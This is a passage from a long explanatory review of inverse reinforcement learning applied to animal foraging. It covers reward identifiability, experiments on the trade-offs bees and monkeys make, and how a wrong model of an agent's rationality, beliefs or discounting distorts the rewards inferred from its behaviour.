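If the reward function is unrestricted, an exogenous variable such as the weather keeps it ambiguous however many environments the biologist uses. If a bee received a bonus whenever the sun shone, every policy would gain the same amount in any given meadow and climate, so the bonus would not change which policy was best.

However, this ambiguity can be harmless. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid where wind also pushed it one cell in a random direction at each step. After they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, a fifth added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if an expert in a new environment could not narrow the set of possible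 rewards any further, every reward still in the set predicts that expert's behaviour correctly.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few attributes can remove the ambiguity. In a standard model from finance, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the rank reached the required 803 and they recovered the three weights exactly. The assumption was true in their simulation because they had built the reward from those attributes.

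If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, changing the environment also cannot remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. The proofs that two environments suffice exclude this case by requiring the reward for an action in a given state to be the same in every environment, whatever state comes next.

### Does the reward stay the same?

The main assumption behind these results is that the expert has the same reward in every environment. A bee that maximises sugar per minute breaks this assumption, because moving to a poorer meadow also changes how much weight it gives to time.

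The theory offers a partial check on whether the reward stayed the same across environments. With 1,000 states and five actions, two environments give 5,000 equations for 2,000 unknown state values, so if the reward changed, usually no single reward fits both. Cao and colleagues therefore state in their theorem that a common reward either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. But a poor fit doesn't prove that the reward changed, because the bee may still have been learning the new meadow, its noise level may have changed, or the assumed discount factor may be wrong.

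### Bees with different weights

The assumption is weaker still when the trips come from several individuals. Suppose half the bees in a hive care only about time and half only about wind. Given a choice between A and G, the first half take G and the second half stay with A. A biologist who pools the trips sees an even split and infers that five minutes matter exactly as much to a bee as two points of wind, although no bee in the hive makes that trade-off.

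Kim and colleagues describe two ways of handling such differences. Some methods assume that all the experts share one reward and differ only in how reliably they pursue it, so they give more weight to the more consistent experts. That would not help here because every bee is perfectly consistent. Other methods sort the demonstrations into clusters and fit a separate reward to each.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, take the second approach for experts who weigh the same attributes differently. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights of each type of expert and calculates the probability that each trip came from each type. It then refits each type's weights by maximum entropy, counting every trip in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps. It also looks for states that are forbidden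 to everyone.

The algorithm was tested on 20 unlabelled trips across a small grid, half by an expert who liked grass and half by one who liked rocks. It recovered both preferences and found that water was off limits. It also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither expert had gone there. A biologist would make the same mistake by concluding that bees can't reach an orchard when they just don't like it.

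The researcher has to choose the number of types beforehand, and the data may provide little evidence for the choice. When Shah and colleagues fitted a single type to trips that came from two, the average log-likelihood per trip was −203.73, compared with −203.70 for two types. The difference was statistically reliable over 50 repetitions, but the correct model made a typical trip only about 3 per cent more probable. A biologist who marks the bees avoids the sorting problem but has far fewer trips for each set of weights.

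In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) recover some of the lost data by assuming that individuals differ in only a few ways. They model each agent's log-odds of choosing one action over another as its own mixture of a few patterns that all the agents share. An agent then needn't visit every state, as long as the agents that do visit a given state differ enough to reveal the shared patterns. For a bee choosing once among complete trips, this structure follows from the weighted sum, with at most one pattern per attribute. For sequences of choices, it is an approximation, because planning ahead makes the log-odds a nonlinear function of the weights.

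Pooling provides information about places that a particular bee never visited, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a single environment. All the agents face the same transitions, so one number per state is still undetermined in each agent's reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state equals a known value for every agent. This assumption serves the same purpose as an economist's anchor action, and their predictions for a new environment depend on it being true.

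### Comparing outcomes directly

Researchers can also ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual model of the answers, the Bradley–Terry model, is the soft-optimal formula with two options. People can compare trips that start in different places. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) points out that a strict preference also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

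The same paper proves that the volume of possible weights shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, if each comparison tests a random direction in the space of weights. Removing x per cent of the volume takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, or about ten for 99.9 per cent. When there are several weights, this result is much weaker than the one for titration. Five attributes have four exchange rates, so a thousandfold reduction in volume, spread evenly across them, narrows the range of each rate by a factor of less than six.

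In practice, the available trips limit which directions comparisons can test, so those directions aren't random. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind from one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would remove, because the feedback gives information only about how possible trips in the first one differ. Randomly chosen comparisons can also miss the attribute that matters most. On grids where touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, two random trips rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Learners taught by such comparisons did worse than those taught by a person who pressed a stop button, usually just before the agent walked into the lava.

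Noisy answers considerably increase the number of comparisons needed. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) shows that the weights can be recovered if the differences between the compared outcomes span all the attributes, and that the number of comparisons needed grows as d/ε², where d is the number of attributes and ε is the error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, whereas bisection with an expert who never errs takes one more per exchange rate.

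A researcher can ask people about outcomes that no real environment offers, such as a journey that is longer in kilometres but identical in every other way. However, their answers about a hypothetical journey may not match what they would do. A bee can only compare flowers it has visited, so for every comparison a biologist must build both options and let the bee learn what each one holds.

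## What have experiments on foraging animals shown about their trade-offs?

Biologists have given bees such choices, usually with two attributes in conflict. Most wanted to know whether bees make a trade-off at all, rather than to measure the exchange rate. But every option a bee takes or rejects gives an inequality, as the flight to patch A did, so the results put rough limits on some exchange rates.

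### Early nectar against distance

*Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees* (Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues, 2011) tested whether bumblebees will fly further to reach the best flower first. Each of 15 bees made 80 foraging trips in a day, alone in an indoor flight room. Five artificial flowers stood in a pentagon with sides of about 4 m. For the first 40 trips, every flower held a fifth of what the bee could carry, and each bee came to favour one of the shortest possible routes. After that, one flower held three fifths of what the bee could carry, six times as much as each of the others.

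The researchers chose the rich flower so that a bee circling in its usual direction might need a detour to visit it first. Five bees needed no detour, five needed one of 18 per cent (about 4 m) and five needed one of 42 per cent (about 9.5 m). By the last 20 trips, all five bees in the 18 per cent group favoured a longer route that began at the rich flower, while all five in the 42 per cent group had kept their old route.

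The bees had to visit all five flowers to fill their crops, so every complete trip yielded the same amount of nectar. The experiment therefore measures how far a bee will fly to get nectar earlier, not how far it will fly to get more.

Suppose the bee's reward depends only on the distance flown and on how early in the trip it collects its nectar. The 18 per cent detour moves the rich flower from fifth place to first and each of the others back by one. The gain is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2, measured in crop loads brought forward by one visit. The 42 per cent detour moves the rich flower from fourth place to first, for a gain of 1.5 by the same calculation. The bees accepted an extra 4 m for a gain of 2 and refused an extra 9.5 m for a gain of 1.5. If they all share one exchange rate, it lies between 2 and 6.3 m of flight for each crop load brought forward by one visit. In still air, though, distance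 and flight time are nearly collinear, so the bees may have been trying to save flight time rather than distance.

A bigger problem with this estimate is that no positive weights on early nectar and short distances can make the detour optimal. A bee in the 18 per cent group could have visited the rich flower first by flying its old circuit backwards, which would have given equally early nectar for less flying, but none of the five did. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that reversing is difficult because the bee would have to learn a new flight between each pair of flowers. In that case, the range of 2 to 6.3 m holds only if we leave out routes that the bee had not learned, and an observer would need to know which ones those were.

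The bees also took time to adjust. In the first 20 trips after the change, they still flew a shortest route more often than one that started at the rich flower. An observer who stopped filming then would have concluded that they wouldn't fly even 4 m extra to visit the rich flower first. Even in the last 20 trips, the bees in the 18 per cent group still varied their route. They used their favourite one only 24 per cent of the time, though that is far more than the 1 in 120 expected by chance.

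A bee's favourite route may partly reflect habit. Gruenenwald (2026) fitted models of route learning to recorded flower visits and found that bees tend to retrace their steps but might never settle on a stable route. In these models, a bee that reinforces each step weakly tends to fly to the nearest flower next, while one that reinforces each step strongly tends to repeat the order in which it first found the flowers. Two bees with the same dislike of distance could therefore fly different routes.

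### Sugar against predators

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *Fearful Foragers*, offered Asian honeybees from three colonies a choice of three feeders and tethered live hornets above some of them. When every feeder held 30 per cent sucrose, the hornets cut visits by 55 to 79 per cent and feeding times by 17 to 33 per cent. The hornets were of two species, one four times as heavy as the other, and the bees avoided the heavier one more. A harmless butterfly didn't deter the bees, so they weren't simply avoiding large insects.

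If these bees follow the soft-optimal formula, and the cuts compare a dangerous feeder with a safe one, a hornet lowers a feeder's value by 0.8 to 1.6 times the noise level. To express this drop as a difference in sugar concentration, we need a test in which the feeders with richer food are also more dangerous. Tan and colleagues ran one in which the first feeder had 15 per cent sucrose and no hornet, the second had 30 per cent and the small hornet, and the third had 45 per cent and the big hornet.

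Individual bees preferred the sweeter feeders when there were no hornets, but visited all three feeders about equally often when hornets were present. Equal visits imply equal values under the soft-optimal formula, so the small hornet offset about 15 percentage points of sucrose and the big one about 30.

These figures are only approximate. The test used 45 bees with up to ten choices each, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the values were equal. An even split could also come from a mixture of bold and timid bees. Nine bees stopped coming before their tenth visit. Staying away may be the most fearful choice, but a comparison of the three feeders doesn't count it.

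It is also unclear how to measure the danger. The tethered hornets killed no bees. At a natural flower patch, the smaller species made about 14 attacks per half hour and caught a bee in 6 per cent of them, while the bigger one made 0.4 attacks per half hour and caught none. If a biologist used these kill rates to measure danger, the bees would seem to fear the safer hornet more. Tan and colleagues suggest that the bigger hornet may have caught none partly because bees are so wary of it. The bees respond to the danger they expect, which an observer cannot infer from the number of deaths.

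The researchers also counted how whole colonies divided their foragers among the feeders. With hornets present, colonies sent similar numbers to all three, just as individual bees had visited all three about equally. Individuals had made fewer visits to the 45 per cent feeder, more to the safe one, and as many as before to the one with the small hornet, whereas colonies sent fewer bees to both dangerous feeders and no more to the safe one, which roughly halved the total number of foragers.

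The likely cause is recruitment. Honeybees dance to direct their nestmates to food, and European honeybees dance less for food at dangerous places. A forager may therefore accept the small hornet's risk for itself without sending others there. A count of bees at a feeder combines the decision to visit with the decision to recruit, so weights fitted to colony counts would show more fear than weights fitted to individual choices. Before inferring "the bee's reward", a biologist has to decide whether it belongs to the forager or the colony. (Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since the individuals fed alone in a cage and the colonies in the open.)

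### Predators, nectar and time

A bee can reduce its risk by looking more carefully, but this takes time. In *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics*, Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018) let 40 bumblebees forage on 16 artificial flowers in two similar shades of yellow. For 30 of the bees, the darker flowers held 50 per cent sucrose and the lighter ones 20 per cent; for the other ten, the lighter flowers held bitter quinine instead. After 200 choices, the researchers put model crab spiders on two of the eight rich flowers. A bee that landed there was trapped between sponge-covered arms for two seconds and got no sugar.

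The bees inspected each flower for between 0.31 and 1.31 seconds. The faster bees collected nectar at a higher rate when there were no spiders, but the more accurate bees did when spiders were present. The effect of an extra half second of inspection therefore depends on whether there are predators, which a fixed weight on time would not capture.

Most of the bees that had two kinds of sugary flower became less accurate at telling them apart once the spiders appeared. They may have been acting cautiously or making mistakes. A rich flower gave about 4 mg of sugar, or 3 mg on average with a one-in-four chance of a spider, and a poor flower gave 0.8 mg. If a bee that couldn't see the spiders deliberately chose a poor flower, it gave up 2.2 mg on average to avoid a one-in-four chance of capture, so avoiding a certain capture was worth at least 8.8 mg to it. But a bee that was busy looking for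 spiders might have confused the two shades of yellow and chosen a poor flower by mistake.

Foragers can also face a trade-off between time and nectar when there are no predators. Popular Science's *Bumblebees carbo-load on the fly* reports that bumblebees will drink from vertical flowers, where they have to hover and feeding takes longer, if the nectar contains enough sugar. According to the article, honeybees conserve energy instead, which again raises the dispute over which currency foragers maximise.

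### Wind

Balfour and Ratnieks (2025), in *Wind alters plant-pollinator community structure, bee foraging rate & movements between plants*, observed wild bees in Edinburgh without offering them a choice. They made 330 one-minute counts of the flowers a bee visited, covering three bee species and three plants. Bees visited 15 per cent more flowers when the wind was below 0.5 m/s than when it was above 2.5 m/s. In 148 separate five-minute censuses, calm patches had 2.94 times as many pollinators as windy ones.

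If each flower held the same amount of nectar in any weather, bees would collect less per minute in wind. The average flower would need to hold 15 per cent more to keep their intake the same. This is quite possible, because total insect visits fell by a factor of about 3.4 (2.94 × 1.15), leaving more time for nectar to build up. Balfour and Ratnieks therefore think moderate wind may have little effect on a bee's energy returns, or may even raise them. They did not measure nectar or energy use, and they cite earlier work in which orchid bees used 30 per cent more energy in windy conditions.

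The 15 per cent difference describes how wind affects foraging, so it belongs in the model of the environment. A bee that didn't mind wind might still need longer to land on a swaying flower. To learn the weight on wind, a biologist would have to see which bees stayed at home, or give them a choice between sheltered and exposed patches. Field recordings could even suggest the wrong sign for this weight. If flowers hold more nectar on windy days, a bee that only wants nectar will seem to like wind.

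### Vervet monkeys

None of these experimenters used IRL. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) applied it to wild vervet monkeys and estimated the discount factor together with the weights. The data came from field trials by Arseneau-Robar and colleagues, who arranged five platforms in a pentagon, 5 m apart. They put half a banana in a container on one platform and three corn kernels on each of the others, and recorded the order in which a monkey visited them.

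Zheng used the 753 trials in which a lone monkey collected everything, and assumed the reward

R = w₁ · food − w₂ · distance.

The half banana counted as 1 unit of food and each portion of corn as 0.05, because the monkeys had preferred banana 20 to 1 in earlier tests. Zheng fitted the weights and γ by maximum entropy, with the noise level set to 1, on four fifths of the trials and tested them on the rest. The best-performing method gave these estimates:

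| First platform visited | Trials | w₁ | w₂ per metre | γ | w₁/w₂ | Log-likelihood per held-out trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn, next to the banana | 183 | 10.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 12.0 m | −2.52 |
| Corn, not next to the banana | 458 | 10.67 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 15.5 m | −2.57 |
| Banana | 112 | 10.66 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 13.6 m | −3.43 |

If the weights are taken at face value, half a banana is worth a walk of 12 to 16 m, and the monkeys hardly discount the future. A portion of corn is worth a walk of less than 1 m, but the next platform is always at least 5 m away. With the weights in the first row, walking 5 m to a portion of corn has a reward of 0.05 × 10.62 − 5 × 0.89 = −3.9. Zheng concludes that the monkeys may care only about the banana, and finds this surprising because they went on to collect all the corn.

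This result is possible because the monkey in the model can't leave. It can only keep walking or incur a penalty for staying put, so it may collect corn it doesn't want. The real monkeys could leave at any time. Zheng removed 29 incomplete trials, some because the monkey had not finished. A monkey that leaves corn behind shows that the corn isn't worth the walk, so some of those trials may have held the best evidence of the corn's value.

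The food weight, w₁, is also less certain than it appears in the table. Every monkey in the data collected all the food, so the total was always the same and only its timing varied. At γ = 0.99, taking the banana on the first move instead of the fourth raises the discounted food total by only 0.03. Zheng's algorithm started w₁ at a random value between 10 and 11, and all the estimates stayed in that range. This includes the estimate in the last row, where the monkey already had the banana when the modelled part of the trial began. Its later moves therefore provide no information about what a banana is worth. Zheng reports that other starting values also led to a negative reward for corn, so that sign may be more reliable than the size of w₁.

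On held-out trials, the model gave the monkey's actual path a typical probability of about 8 per cent in the first two groups and 3 per cent in the third. A monkey that always moved to a random unvisited platform would follow each of the 24 possible orders with a probability of 4.2 per cent, a log-likelihood of −3.18. The fitted model did better than random choice for monkeys that started at corn and worse for those that started at the banana. It matched the average discounted distance in each group to within about 0.6 m, but the earlier sections showed that matching totals does not guarantee correct weights.

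The monkeys' first choice, which Zheng left out of the fitted model, is a further test of the reward. With γ below 1, the same reward implies that a monkey equally far from all five platforms should start with the banana. Only 15 per cent did, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Zheng suggests that the first choice may also depend on where the monkey came from, who was watching and how good it was at opening the container, none of which is on the list of attributes.

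Zheng also modelled trials with two monkeys. The best models gave a γ of 0.86 for dominant monkeys and 0.65 for subordinate ones, as if competition made them less patient. But the estimate for subordinates depends heavily on how the model represents the competitor. Under two of the three versions, the likelihood was highest at γ = 0.01. The records also didn't distinguish a monkey that was waiting from one that was still opening the container. Zheng advises caution with these results.

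For future experiments, Zheng recommends recording times, tracking movements more precisely and using more platforms in different layouts. Experimenters could also put out several bananas or a third type of food. This last suggestion would help most in identifying the weights if the monkeys could also leave, because they would then have to choose how much food to collect as well as the order in which to collect it.

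### Worms, birds and mice

Researchers have applied IRL to other animals, but mostly to find out where an animal wants to go. An early example, *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), studied the worm *C. elegans*. According to Zheng's review, fed worms tended to move towards the temperature they grew up at, and starved worms tended to move away from it. Zheng also describes a study that inferred separate weights for each pigeon in a flock, and another that used a recovered reward to fill gaps in the GPS tracks of seabirds.

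Much of the work on mice uses a dark labyrinth with 127 positions and water at one of them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses two groups of ten mice, one group short of water, that explored it for seven hours. The method lets each animal switch between several reward functions, which it calls intentions. For the thirsty mice, it found one that favours going straight to the water and another that favours returning to the entrance. The researchers named them "thirsty" and "tired", although a mouse might return to the entrance for other reasons.

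Depriving an animal of food or water is a useful way to check IRL, because the experimenter knows which way the reward should change. In experiments on worms and thirsty mice, the inferred rewards changed in the expected direction. The results also show that an animal's weights can change within hours, so a biologist who pools a whole day of bee trips may be averaging over several rewards.

Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the movements of mice that explored an arena with no set task, then compares them with dopamine levels in part of the brain. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for about a tenth of the variation in dopamine. In the standard theory, dopamine signals a prediction error, R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus a potential-shaping term. Adding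 such a term produces an equivalent reward, so even a perfect match with dopamine would not show which of the equivalent rewards the animal has.

None of this work on mice gives exchange rates between attributes such as water and distance. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, express the reward as a weighted sum, but an algorithm learns the attributes from the animal's movements. The result can describe how grooming and turning combine, but we can't use it to work out how far a mouse would walk for a drink.

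### Bees and all five attributes

No published study appears to use IRL to estimate how a bee weighs nectar, flight time, distance, wind and predators. The closest is *Buzz, Choose, Forget*, which applies standard IRL and imitation algorithms to 80 honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. The sugar was always in the arm with more visual symbols, so the reward was 1 for the correct arm and 0 for the other, and the bees had nothing to trade off.

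Maximum causal entropy produced policies that made far fewer mistakes than the bees, many of which were still learning. Adversarial IRL reproduced the bees' records with zero error in all five datasets, but didn't explain how the bees made their decisions. The researchers' model imitates each bee by switching between simple learning rules, and it fitted best when it compared only the last seven or so trials. The best number of trials was five to seven in cold weather and seven to ten in hot weather. If bees use less of their past experience in the cold, their choices may change with the weather even when their weights don't.

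No experiment described here was designed to test a trade-off between more than two of the five attributes. Wang, Chittka and Ings came closest to three, because their bees could also take extra time to avoid spiders. Combining the separate results would require a common unit. If we knew how many metres a bee would fly for a milligram of sugar, and how many milligrams it would give up to avoid a hornet, we could work out how far it would fly to avoid a hornet. But these results can't be combined that way, because Lihoreau and colleagues varied how early the nectar came, while Tan and colleagues studied a different species and varied how sweet the nectar was.

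Even if the separate results shared a common unit, they might not combine, because a bee might fear hornets more in a strong wind if wind makes it harder to escape. A biologist could find this out only by varying wind and the threat from hornets in the same experiment.

A joint experiment that also tested for such interactions would need more than the six patches that five weights require, and each bee would have to learn them all. Tan and colleagues took about two days to train each bee on three feeders, and the bumblebees in the flight room took more than 20 trips to adjust to a change in the nectar alone.

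## What happens when the forager is not optimal or the model of it is wrong?

In the flight-room experiment, bumblebees kept to their old routes for many trips after one flower became much richer than the others. The soft-optimal model cannot describe this behaviour because it allows only for random mistakes.

If a forager makes a systematic mistake, an observer whose model leaves it out will take it for a preference. Suppose a bee would give up 1.1 mg of sugar to save a minute, but overestimates the length of every flight by 20 per cent. It makes the same choices as a bee that judges time accurately and would give up 1.32 mg. As the observer analyses more film, the estimate therefore converges to 1.32 mg, and the observer becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

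Misjudging the amount of random error does less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this rescales the whole reward, which leaves the exchange rates right. That holds only if the noise is the same everywhere. If a bee's noise doubles on windy days, every difference in value looks half as large on those days, and the observer will conclude that sugar, time and distance all matter less to the bee when it is windy.

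### Beliefs and weights

The threat of a hornet lowers a patch's value to a bee by the chance the bee expects of meeting one, multiplied by the loss it assigns to a meeting. One bee might expect a hornet on 5 per cent of visits and treat a meeting as a loss of 20 mg of sugar. Another might expect one on 10 per cent of visits and treat a meeting as a loss of 10 mg. Both bees value the patch at 1 mg less and make the same choices, so an observer can infer only the product of belief and weight. If hornets really appear on 2 per cent of visits and the observer assumes that the bees know this, the observer will estimate the loss per meeting at 50 mg, which is too high for both bees.

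Adding patches shows how dangerous the bee thinks each patch is relative to the others. If the threat at a second patch lowers its value by 3 mg, the bee must think that patch is three times as dangerous as the first, but we still don't know how dangerous it thinks either one is. To separate belief from weight, an experimenter has to teach the bee a known hornet rate. If both bees learn that hornets now appear on 20 per cent of visits, the patch loses 4 mg of value for the first bee and 2 mg for the second. However, a frightened bee visits the patch less often, so it takes longer to learn the new rate.

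Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when rewards, beliefs and the discount factor all have to be inferred together. In the model with 1,000 states and five actions, an observer would have to infer about five million unknowns from the policy's 4,000 numbers. Nearly all of these unknowns are beliefs about where each action leads. When the reward is known, economists can sometimes infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve. The study also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

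The same problem arises with human preferences. In an essay on learning human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

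### Impatience

Assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead to a wrong estimate of the forager's preferences. In the clover and heather example, a bee with γ = 0.9 that values a unit of nectar as much as avoiding one minute of flight gains 1.04 more from the heather trip than from the clover trip. A bee with γ = 0.7 gains the same if it values a unit of nectar as much as avoiding 6.6 minutes of flight. With a noise level of 1, both fly to the heather 74 per cent of the time. The estimates for subordinate monkeys varied widely with the model of the competitor, which shows how poorly behaviour can constrain the discount factor.

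According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that the discount factor is identifiable from behaviour if the agent's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts who plan over different horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factor.

These results assume the agent discounts each further step by the same factor. Many psychologists think people discount hyperbolically, which means a short delay matters much more when it is about to begin than when it is far off. Someone may then plan to start a tedious job tomorrow but put it off again when tomorrow comes.

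Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last possible day. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a fully rational person would either write it on the first day or never. They fitted a soft-optimal model with an unknown noise level. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to the person caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When the person finally wrote it, the estimate returned roughly to its starting value, because the model now explained the whole record as noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the paper.

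### Attitudes to risk

Leslie Real's bumblebees preferred flowers that each held 2 µl of nectar to flowers that held the same amount on average but two thirds of which were empty. An observer who models the bees as maximising average reward must attribute this preference to something else, such as a liking for the blue of the constant flowers. Real ruled that out by swapping the two colours, but field observers can rarely run such a clear test.

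One remedy is to model the whole range of outcomes. Most IRL methods adjust the reward until the expert and the learner collect the same amount on average, so they cannot distinguish two rewards with the same average but different variability. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces this comparison of averages with first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for every amount, the expert is no more likely than the learner to end up with a total reward of that amount or less. The method fits a distribution of rewards for each state and action that comes as close as possible to meeting this condition, so it estimates how much a reward varies as well as its average.

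The method still needs an assumption about the learner's attitude to risk. In their main experiments, the researchers had the learner maximise the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes. By that measure, Real's steady flowers are worth 2 µl and the variable ones nothing. The researchers chose this measure beforehand rather than inferring it from the expert.

A simpler formula shows why that choice matters. Suppose a bee values a flower at its average yield minus k times its variance. The variable flowers have a variance of 8, so the bees' 85 per cent preference for the steady ones implies that k is about 0.22, in units of the noise in the bee's choices. The experimenter can calculate k because they filled the flowers and know the variance. An observer who also has to infer the variance from the bee's choices can again determine only the product of k and the variance, because strong caution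 about a slightly variable reward leads to the same choices as mild caution about a very variable one.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

So far, the observer has had some idea of what kind of mistake the bee might make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such idea. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many pairs give the same result. These four all fit a bee that flies to patch A:

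| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Takes the best trip | Likes sugar, dislikes flying and predators |
| Takes the worst trip | Dislikes sugar, likes flying and predators |
| Does what this bee does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this bee does, 0 for anything else |

Every possible reward fits the observed behaviour, because a planner like the one in the third row can be paired with any reward. Observing the bee in new environments doesn't help, because a bee that always takes the worst trip under a reversed reward chooses the same trip in every meadow as an optimal bee with the original reward.

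Someone who wanted to help the agent would therefore have no safe policy to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the helper chooses, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of minus signs, so the first two rows are almost equally simple. The last two rows are close to the simplest explanations possible. Any pair that fits must generate the bee's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour, and the programs for these two rows are only slightly longer.

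A realistic account of the agent is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its size. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture and support it with examples from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A bee may have fewer biases to list, which would weaken this part of the argument but not resolve the tie between the first two rows. Natural selection doesn't resolve it either, because it acts on behaviour, and both bees collect the same amount of sugar.

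### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or a reasonable way of pursuing it. They argue that people already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For a bee, one might assume that it usually picks the flower it prefers when two familiar flowers differ only in sugar. If it picks the sweeter one, sugar has a positive weight, which rules out the hypothesis that the bee always takes the worst trip. The observer can then allow for mistakes in harder choices. Every IRL method already includes such an assumption, because calling the forager "optimal" or "soft-optimal" is an assumption about how it plans.

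A weaker assumption is that the planner is near soft-optimal and that data can reveal the rest. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a planner from data in 2019 and had significant practical difficulties.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. If the player were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would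 also have to know what each variable in the program stands for, and neurons are not labelled with what they represent.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains an algorithm on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. The algorithm learns how behaviour relates to reward and uses this to infer the reward behind new behaviour, even if the agents are far from optimal. An experimenter can collect such examples from people by giving them a goal and recording how they pursue it, but nobody has a set of known rewards for bees.

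Knowing how an animal senses and learns may be more useful to a biologist. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the animal acts rationally on beliefs that may be wrong, and infer those beliefs together with its costs. They simulated an agent that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears at random. Coloured lights give an unreliable hint about whether a box holds food. Each piece of food is worth 1, opening a box costs 0.3 and each step of travel costs 0.2. In the first box, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 per step and disappears from a full one with probability 0.05, but the agent believes the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. They recovered both the agent's beliefs and its costs from its actions and the colours it saw.

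This works because the mistaken belief has a different effect at different times. Ignoring the colours, the agent overestimates the chance of finding food for the first eight steps after emptying the box, then underestimates it. It will therefore be too eager to open the box at first and too reluctant later, and no fixed penalty for opening it would produce both errors. The method also assumes that the agent knows how the task works, apart from those numbers, and updates its beliefs correctly. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to continuous movement and to cases where the observer can't record everything the animal senses.

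An observer can also model how an expert learns, but that model has to be right. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still finding out which of several options is best. In one test with four options and 2,000 rounds, the researchers gave the observer the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities but a wrong assumption about how uncertain the demonstrator had been at the start. This made the inferred values wrong, most of all when the mistake concerned the best option, because every relevant comparison involves that option.

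### Which mistaken models still work

No model of an expert is exactly right, so it matters which errors are tolerable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this question for the three common models, assuming unlimited data and the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. They counted an error as tolerable if the inferred reward had the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

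| The observer assumes that the expert | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is optimal | Only if this is true | Not guaranteed even if this is true |
| Is soft-optimal and expects to act optimally later | If the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only if nothing but the noise level is wrong |
| Maximises causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if nothing but the noise level is wrong |

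The middle row allows the widest range of mistakes. A bee's mistakes could follow almost any pattern, and the observer would still find the best action in each state, as long as the bee chooses that action most often. An expert that maximises causal entropy can break this condition, because it may often choose a worse action that leaves more options open.

Recovering the right optimal policy is not enough for a biologist. Patch A is the best choice for all three bees, so the policy can't show whether a bee minds time, distance or wind.

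### How much a small error matters

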